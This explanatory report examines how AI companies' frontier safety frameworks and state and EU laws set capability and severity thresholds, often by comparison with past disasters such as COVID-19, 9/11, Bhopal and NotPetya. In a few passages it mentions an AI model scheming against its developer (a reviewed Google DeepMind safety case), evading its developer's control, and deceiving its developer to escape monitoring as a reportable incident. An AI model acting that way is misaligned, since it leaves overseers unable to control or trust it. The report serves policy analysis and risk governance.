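# How frontier AI safety frameworks use past disasters to define dangerous capabilities

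## What does it mean to tie a danger threshold to a past event?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out which model abilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frameworks cover large-scale harm from biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond what people can supervise.

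Most of these harms have never been caused by an AI model, so companies and lawmakers describe them largely by comparing them with a pandemic that everybody remembers, a known class of weapon, a number of deaths or dollars, or a familiar type of attacker. The point of comparison is the anchor. An anchor gives content to words such as "severe" or "catastrophic", which readers could otherwise interpret however they like. But it also carries over assumptions from the old case, which can make the new danger look smaller or larger than it is.

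### If a model can do this, then these safeguards

The frameworks have different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve such documents for the organisation SaferAI, describes an "if-then" relationship that should be central to each. If a measurable sign of risk appears, then the safeguards must meet a set standard. A developer that cannot meet the standard should stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

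Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has two such levels. A model that reaches "High" needs security controls during development and robust safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and that the safeguards it had built in the meantime were good enough for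 release. OpenAI had therefore begun taking precautions before anyone had shown that Astra met the threshold. It had done the same in biology with an earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*. In the system card, its published account of the product's tests and safeguards, OpenAI treated the launch as High while conceding that it had no definitive evidence that the product reached that level.

A company can later weaken the "then" part of an if-then commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic first committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, then dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. It kept the protections it already had. Anthropic mainly argued that a company that pauses alone merely falls behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund also report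 a second argument, that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it triggered very costly measures. Loosely worded thresholds leave a company more room to act on that incentive.

### From one company's policy to law

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not yet published a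 framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

METR finds nine elements that recur across the twelve documents, including protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, conditions for halting development, and tests meant to draw out everything a model can do. All of the documents except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's include capability thresholds. The texts also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, up to version 3.4, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds.

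Lawmakers then built on the companies' frameworks. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. Williams and Freund also include New York's RAISE Act among the laws that built on company frameworks.

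A company drafts the standard and is then answerable for breaching it, which gives it a reason to draft carefully, and perhaps also vaguely. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) alongside its existing Preparedness Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but the newer document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the older one.

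### Capability, severity and risk

Three kinds of threshold are easy to confuse, partly because one framework may contain more than one of them.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers support, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such a system would meet the threshold whether or not anyone ever followed the instructions.

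A severity threshold describes how bad an outcome has to be before it counts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold in a footnote on the first page, which defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition doesn't mention AI models, so an earthquake could also meet it.

A risk threshold limits the probability of a specified harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An equivalent rule for AI would allow a developer to release a model only if the chance of its contributing to a given number of deaths in a year stays below a set figure.

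Of these, the risk threshold comes closest to what the public presumably cares about, as the Forum concedes, but developers mostly chose capability thresholds. The Forum explains that aviation regulators have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have little historical data, may face unprecedented failures, and must account for social and technical interactions that nobody can model well. Setting a risk threshold would also require a difficult public debate about how much risk is acceptable in return for what benefit. Developers can at least measure capabilities. The Forum also considers thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is even easier to measure, but the Forum regards it as a first filter at best, since a smaller model may turn out to be dangerous and a larger one harmless.

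This is the developers' account of their own choice, and it is convenient for them, because a company that names no probability cannot be caught exceeding it. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Still, the difficulty is real, because a probability has to be inferred from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and there are almost no past catastrophes with an AI model among their causes.

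Companies adopted these thresholds because they had too few past cases to estimate how often such harms happen. The thresholds can still draw heavily on historical comparisons, since one past event is enough to show the size or kind of harm they cover. These comparisons leave open how likely the harm is.

### One threshold taken apart

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the High threshold for biological and chemical capability in one sentence, and nearly every phrase in it depends on a comparison. In outline, a model reaches High if it helps a certain kind of person towards making a certain kind of weapon, and that help exceeds what older tools gave by a certain amount.

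The person is a "novice", whom OpenAI defines as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". This is an actor profile, meaning the skills and resources that a threshold assumes an attacker has. The definition excludes laypeople and trained specialists. OpenAI does not specify how much money or time the novice has, or how many helpers.

The help must be "meaningful counterfactual assistance". "Counterfactual" refers to the difference between what the novice achieves with the model and what the same novice would have achieved without it. This difference is usually called uplift. OpenAI attaches no number to "meaningful", so somebody has to judge how much uplift is enough.

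Without the model, the novice is assumed to have "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. The choice of year matters because comparing each new model with the tools of 2021 will produce different results from comparing it with last year's models.

The weapon is one of the "known biological or chemical threats". In the same table, OpenAI describes the risk as more likely and more frequent terror events by non-state actors using "known reference-class threats". The link to the past is clearest here, because the novice at this level reproduces a threat that already exists. The danger is that more people could do it.

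The sentence relies on the footnote's definition of severe harm. OpenAI tracks a category of capability only if it can describe a plausible path to harm that meets this definition. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale, with that type of attacker or for that cost using existing tools, with 2021 again as the example. OpenAI therefore uses the past both to decide what to track and to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

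Some known chemical or biological threats could kill only a handful of people. Read literally, OpenAI's High threshold would cover a model that helped a novice make one of these, even though the outcome would fall far below severe harm. OpenAI's threat model (its description of the path from capability to harm, with the actor and the steps) presumably specifies which known threats count, but the threshold itself does not list them. The threshold also requires only help to "create" a threat, not to deploy it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, referred to weapons that people "create/obtain and deploy", and Amazon's framework has a similar phrase. On its face, OpenAI's threshold is easier to cross, because making a weapon is only part of using it.

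OpenAI also uses precedent to separate its two capability levels. High capabilities increase risks that already exist, while Critical ones bring a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Yet OpenAI still uses known agents to define how dangerous an unprecedented biological weapon would need to be. The new agent should be comparable to one in "Class A" of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which OpenAI describes as having high mortality and being easy to transmit. Some comparison like this seems hard to avoid, because without one the people who test the model would have nothing to look for.

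### The kinds of anchor

The wordings that METR collected, together with later revisions, contain anchors of six kinds:

- events: a past disaster that serves as the measure, as COVID-19 does for biological harm;
- weapon classes: OpenAI's CDC Class A agent, or Meta's weapons "with capabilities equivalent to known agents";
- sums of harm: the deaths and dollars in OpenAI's footnote, or the lower figures in California's law;
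- actors: OpenAI's novice, or the expert with PhD-level education in Microsoft's framework;
- baseline years: 2021 for the tools an attacker already has, 2024 for the output of OpenAI's own researchers;
- past rates of progress: in Anthropic's version 3.0, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

Some thresholds are not tied to a past event. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, allows a model's release only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry. Anyone with the question set can check that figure, but it does not measure how much harm the answers could do.

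By contrast, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework defines a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the uplift a model gives "in reference scenarios", resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold does not identify these scenarios, so an outsider who wants to know whether a model has crossed it must first find out what Google DeepMind is comparing the model's effects with.

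## How many deaths or dollars count as a catastrophe?

Some severity thresholds, including Google DeepMind's "severe scale", have no number. Among those that do, the thresholds for human harm range from more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, in California and New York law, to thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The dollar thresholds vary much more, from $500 million in a California bill that the governor vetoed to hundreds of billions in OpenAI's framework. These numbers help determine which harms a company plans for and, in California, which incidents it must report to the state.

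### What the companies count as severe

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for severe harm. In the footnote that defines the term, it explains that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The threshold is a minimum; for the Critical level in biology, the framework describes a new agent that could kill millions.

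OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets a much lower threshold. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" rather than adopting a statutory definition. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with California's figures in separate compliance documents. Most people would call an airliner crash that killed a hundred people a catastrophe, even though it would not destabilise any global system. In practice, the policy's two examples set a threshold far above California's. The policy does indicate a size for one of its own thresholds, by comparing the consequences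 of new biological and chemical weapons with those of COVID-19.

Google DeepMind gives no figure because it thinks society should decide where to draw the line between two extremes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) quotes the company's earlier definition of severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The company includes the permanent destruction of humanity and excludes any harm that happens regularly, such as a self-driving car crash, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

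Barrett and colleagues reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In it, the company argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers objected that nobody can check such an argument without knowing what scale of harm it covers. They wrote that the company has to name a scale itself, since society hasn't agreed on one. That seems right, at least for a safety case, because the strength of the claim that a model "could not cause severe harm" depends on what "severe" means.

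xAI went from having figures to having none. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) focused on requests that posed a foreseeable risk of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) refers to its "significance and severity thresholds", but its sections on identifying and accepting risks contain no number of deaths or dollars.

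### What the laws count as catastrophic

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Its term "critical harm" covered "mass casualties", which it did not define, and damage of at least $500 million. The dollar threshold applied only to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to models that acted with limited human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted only if it caused mass casualties, regardless of the financial damage. The definition also included other grave harms of comparable severity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

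Its successor, Senate Bill 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a harm above a certain size. That size is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. Either is enough. But the harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

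- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 11 September hearing, lists what the law excludes: information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and falls in the value of shares.

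New York's definition is now almost identical to California's. When the governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, it covered "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq. In 2026 the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that text with California's wording, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and its list of conduct. The codified definitions, in the New York State Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026), specify that property may be tangible or intangible and take effect on 1 January 2027.

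The European Union does not set death or dollar thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, contrasts the high casualty and dollar thresholds in US bills with a broader European approach that includes disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. Under the EU's Code of Practice, severity does affect how quickly a company must report an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that a company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A regulator can apply these criteria without estimating the damage in dollars.

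China's government counts AI among the sources of emergencies but has not published a death threshold specific to AI. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines from September 2025 set four severity levels for generative AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They call this definition consistent with the most severe tier of China's natural disaster relief plan and with California's SB 53, though the match with SB 53 is loose because its threshold is $1 billion.

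| Definition | Version or date | People | Money | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | Any |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | "a single incident" |
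| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | No figure | No figure | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| Google DeepMind, as Barrett and colleagues quote it | April 2025 | No figure | No figure | "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | "more than one hundred deaths" | "over $1 billion in damages" | "weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure" |
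| California Legislature, SB 1047 | Passed August 2024, vetoed | "mass casualties" | "at least five hundred million dollars" | Weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by a model, comparable harms |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "more than one billion dollars" in property damage or loss | "a single incident" with listed conduct |
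| New York State Legislature, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" | "more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property" | "a single incident" with listed conduct |
| EU Code of Practice, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | July 2025 | No figure | No figure | For the two-day deadline, "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" |
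| Zhang and colleagues, on China | June 2026 | "at least dozens of casualties" | "billions of dollars worth of damage" | An AI catastrophe, in the researchers' own definition |

### Why OpenAI works with two definitions

OpenAI's higher dollar figure is at least 200 times its lower one, if "hundreds of billions" means at least two hundred billion. The higher death toll is about 40 times the lower one, if "thousands" means at least two thousand.

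OpenAI adopted a figure close to the statutory one mostly because the Frontier Governance Framework exists to satisfy Californian and European law. The company keeps the older Preparedness Framework for what it regards as the most serious risks, and acknowledges that it "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". A company can reasonably use both thresholds. A bank, for instance, might report every transaction above a legal limit but alert its chief executive only above a higher limit of its own.

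Although the severity bar is 200 times lower, it does not catch weaker models in biology. The second and third of the three tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The second tier, for example, keeps the High threshold's references to novices, known threats and the tools of 2021. OpenAI could lower the severity figure without changing the capability thresholds because they never depended closely on it. Read literally, the High threshold already covered weapons that would kill only a few people.

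The newer framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the lower figure doesn't explain. The more likely reason is that the EU Code's categories are these two, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

California's law counts people who die or are seriously injured, but OpenAI's paraphrase of it in the Frontier Governance Framework counts only "fatalities". OpenAI writes that its definition "includes" risks of this size and that it means to cover catastrophic risks under the Californian act, so the law's wording presumably takes precedence. Taken alone, OpenAI's wording would not cover an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured hundreds.

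### Where the figures came from

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the 16 July hearing, California's draft bill covered death or serious injury to more than 100 people. It also covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, legislators had lowered the number to 50 and removed "scheme, or course of conduct".

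For the September hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how the bill had become narrower in response to its opponents. The list includes the exclusion of share prices but not the change from 100 people to 50, which brings more harms within the law. The bill's supporters may have obtained the lower number in return for narrower wording elsewhere, but that is a guess. The committee's account of the bill gives no reason for choosing 100, 50 or $1 billion.

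SB 1047's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but they don't tie its $500 million threshold to any past loss either. The bill would have adjusted that sum for inflation every year from 2026. New York's definition has no such adjustment, so its $1 billion threshold will gradually fall in real terms. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53 is clearer because it replaced "mass casualties" with a number, but the committee's account of the bill gives no empirical basis for that number.

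SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires the developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and to report certain incidents. A low threshold burdens a company much less when only disclosure depends on it, which may be part of why a threshold of 50 people was acceptable.

New York set its threshold at 50 to match California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, presents the 2026 amendment as an alignment with California's law. xAI's figures also look borrowed. Its hundred deaths and billion dollars match the numbers in the Californian draft of July 2025, and xAI published them six weeks after legislators had last amended that draft. But xAI names no source for them, and it counted only deaths, while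 the draft also counted serious injuries.

Only two groups of researchers explained how they chose a figure. Zhang and colleagues referred to a government's plan for natural disasters. Barrett and colleagues, who needed a definition to review Google DeepMind's argument, looked at the RAISE Act and the harm scale of Britain's National Protective Security Authority. On that scale, "severe" harm means billions of pounds, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Barrett and colleagues settled on more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

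To show that severe harm does not require much stealth, they then cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. That loss is less than half of their own $1 billion threshold and also below SB 1047's $500 million. The inconsistency is minor, but it suggests that the exact number had little influence on what they considered severe.

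The death and dollar thresholds therefore differ from reference points such as COVID-19 or a CDC list. Nobody has published a derivation of any of these thresholds from a particular disaster, and the best-documented ones come from scales that governments use for ordinary emergencies. A conventional figure is still useful because it gives developers and regulators the same threshold. But if nobody has said what that threshold is meant to separate, evidence about AI can hardly show that it is set in the wrong place.

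### Eight disasters measured against the definitions

Past events help show how much these definitions differ. The human tolls below are commonly published figures from the World Health Organization for COVID-19, the Indian government for the Bhopal gas leak, and Tokyo hospitals' triage for the sarin attack by the sect Aum Shinrikyo. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated what the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost New York City. For the anthrax letters, the FBI put the total damage above $1 billion, while Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia calculated about $320 million for decontamination.

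The costs of the computer incidents are less certain. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage. The insurer Parametrix estimated that a faulty update by the security firm CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to the largest American companies. Barrett and colleagues put the United Kingdom's losses at "$2 billion or more", but the headline they cite gives "up to" £2.3 billion, which is a maximum. The last case is the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, which the FBI attributed to North Korean hackers.

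No frontier AI model is known to have played a part in any of the eight events. The answers in the table are based only on each event's size, as if a model had played whatever part the definition requires.

| Event | Toll or loss | OpenAI, "severe harm" | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and RAISE | xAI, August 2025 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, from 2020 | More than 7 million confirmed deaths | Yes | Yes, if a pandemic is one incident | Yes, if a pandemic is one incident | Yes | Yes |
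| 11 September 2001 | 2,977 deaths; $33–36 billion for New York City | Yes, on deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bhopal, 1984 | More than 5,000 deaths; over 500,000 people injured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 13 deaths, later 14; 54 patients in critical or severe condition | No | No | Yes, narrowly | No | Probably |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths, 17 others ill; $320 million to over $1 billion | No | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | Probably not |
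| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion for large US companies | No | Probably | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the eight meet OpenAI's higher threshold, all because of their death tolls. None of the computer incidents comes close. NotPetya, often described as the costliest cyberattack on record, did perhaps a twentieth of the economic damage specified in OpenAI's footnote. So when OpenAI tracks cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, it is looking for an attack far more expensive than any so far, or one that kills large numbers of people. Anthropic's threshold, "fundamental destabilization of global systems", is stricter still. COVID-19 meets it, and whether 11 September does is debatable.

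Whether the Tokyo attack counts as a catastrophe depends partly on which injuries a definition includes. Hospitals examined more than 5,000 people, but most had mild symptoms or none. Seventeen were in critical condition and 37 in severe condition. The attack just meets SB 53's threshold, because the dead and the seriously injured together number more than 50. It falls short of OpenAI's threshold, which is stated in "fatalities", and of xAI's, which is a hundred deaths. It would count as mass casualties under SB 1047 if every patient were considered a casualty. New York's definitions do not include "serious injury", so a court would have to decide whom to count in a borderline case.

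#### Damage to property

The state laws count "damage to, or loss of, property", which is narrower than economic damage. Most of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage was from cancelled flights and missed business, and the computers worked again once somebody removed the faulty file, so a court probably wouldn't find a billion dollars of damaged property. OpenAI's phrase "property damages or losses" is looser and may well cover lost revenue.

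The case for counting NotPetya's losses as property damage is stronger, because the program made data permanently unreadable and companies had to replace thousands of machines. The drug maker Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Cleaning the buildings contaminated by the anthrax letters cost about a third of a billion dollars, so that attack reaches California's figure only if the FBI's wider total also counts as property damage.

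Excluding share prices leaves out what could be the largest losses. If a model's actions set off a stock market panic that erased $300 billion in a day, neither state would count that loss. The same panic might qualify as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which refers to "economic damage" without this exception.

#### A single incident

Most of the eight events are single incidents under any interpretation. A pandemic is harder to classify because it has one beginning but millions of infections, though a court would probably treat the release of the pathogen as the incident. The anthrax letters went out in two batches three weeks apart, so counting each batch as a separate incident would mean less harm per incident.

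Suppose a criminal group uses a model to rob a thousand companies of $2 million each. The total is $2 billion, but each robbery is arguably its own incident, in which case the final version of SB 53 counts none of them as a catastrophe. The July draft would have covered such cases with the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", and SB 1047 referred to a "series of cyberattacks", but the final law has neither phrase. OpenAI tracks a category only if the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", which similarly excludes slow damage that somebody could still repair.

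#### Conduct and material contribution

The state definitions require both a minimum amount of harm and certain conduct by the model, and the conduct requirement is harder to meet. It would exclude several of these events even if a model had been deeply involved. A chatbot that helped the September 11 hijackers plan their attack, for example, would have assisted in killing nearly 3,000 people. But "expert-level assistance" counts only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the hijackers used knives and aircraft. For other crimes, the model must act on its own, with no meaningful human oversight.

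The July draft covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so it would have included a human hacking team that wrote malware like NotPetya with a model's help. The enacted law covers such an attack only if the model conducts it without meaningful oversight or escapes someone's control.

Most accidents also fall outside the definition. If a model running a chemical plant mistakenly caused a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, it would not have built a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and an honest mistake is not murder or assault. The event would not legally be a catastrophe, even though the deaths would exceed California's threshold a hundredfold. SB 1047 was broader because it included conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence, which could well describe how a badly run plant operates.

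Even when the conduct fits, the model must have contributed "materially", which neither state quantifies. A model's contribution would probably count if it had solved a problem that Aum Shinrikyo's chemists could not, but not if it had given them information already in a library, because publicly accessible information is excluded. In the many cases between these, where a model saves an attacker some weeks of work, the outcome would depend on expert witnesses.

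### Has any AI incident met a legal definition?

No authority is known to have found that an AI incident met California's definition. If thieves hijacked an AI tool inside a cryptocurrency exchange and used it to steal as much as Bybit lost, the theft would exceed the law's $1 billion threshold, and stolen cryptocurrency is a loss of property on any ordinary reading.

The rest of the definition would still raise difficulties. The tool would have to run on a frontier model, which in both states means one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would also have to have committed the theft without meaningful human oversight or evaded its user's control. People who hijack a tool take it out of its owner's control, but they presumably supervise it themselves, and the law does not specify whose oversight counts. Finally, the model would have to have contributed materially to the theft,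 which would depend on whether the tool made the theft possible or was one convenience among many in an operation that would have succeeded anyway.

If officials found that an incident met the definition, outsiders might not learn of it quickly. In California, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the public records law. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The category is also much wider than catastrophe. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, the theft of a model's weights if somebody is hurt as a result, a loss of control that injures even one person, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody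 is harmed.

From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and its yearly summaries start in January 2028. Unless both states break down their totals by type of incident, readers will not be able to tell a billion-dollar theft from a case in which a model misled its developer but harmed nobody.

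## Which outbreaks and weapons do the biological thresholds refer to?

Seven leading developers have published biological thresholds, but only Anthropic names an outbreak in its threshold, COVID-19. OpenAI refers to an official US list of dangerous agents. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon refer to known weapons, novel weapons or mass casualties without naming a past case, and xAI bases its threshold on a model's answers to test questions.

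Anthropic and OpenAI both use these comparisons in their upper thresholds, which mainly concern a model that helps skilled people make something new. Their lower thresholds concern a model that helps beginners make a weapon that already exists. The companies largely agree on the lower threshold but much less on the upper one.

### What the developers agree on

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the biological thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in its *Issue Brief* on biosafety (May 2025). It found slight variations on one idea, that a model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with the other resources they have.

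Every company qualifies the help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about how much that is. The companies also choose different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with those available in 2023, while Amazon and Meta use whatever is publicly available at the time. The Forum sees an advantage in a fixed year because, if all tools improve together, each new model will add little to the current ones even while the absolute danger grows. But a fixed year may become too rigid as the risk from other sources changes.

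Amazon and Meta require that the attacker be able to do the work "reliably" or "consistently", so a single success would not count. The Forum adds that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. It therefore recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

Like OpenAI's High threshold, the shared threshold has no minimum amount of harm. Some companies added their own minimum, such as Google DeepMind's "mass casualty event", but Amazon's threshold referred only to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring how much models help low-skilled attackers.

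### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (effective 31 March 2025) had two thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model reached the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic assumed that these people had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic required stronger safeguards at this level because many more people could cause damage with these weapons, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

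Anthropic added the upper threshold, CBRN-4, in version 2.1. It described a model that could "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. Anthropic's examples were designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic defined this threshold by the kind of institution a model could help, without including a past event or an amount of harm.

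Anthropic replaced this wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a full rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. A model now reaches the upper threshold if it can significantly help attackers make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for "catastrophic damages far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The example attacker is now a "moderately resourced expert-backed" team instead of a state programme. The lower threshold describes the same attacker as before, but now requires the weapons to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Neither threshold includes radiological or nuclear weapons any longer.

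In the policy, Anthropic explains the rewrite mostly by arguing that one company cannot keep the overall risk low by itself. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models. Neither reason explains why COVID-19 became the measure. In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic judged that its models did not meet the new threshold. The report mentions past catastrophes "in this category such as COVID-19", so Anthropic presumably meant biological and chemical disasters rather than, say, wars.

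Anthropic left these thresholds unchanged in versions 3.1 and 3.2, then rewrote the upper one again in version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new wording. To reach this threshold, a model must now be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could take a new agent from design to deployment without having to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists", as it otherwise would.

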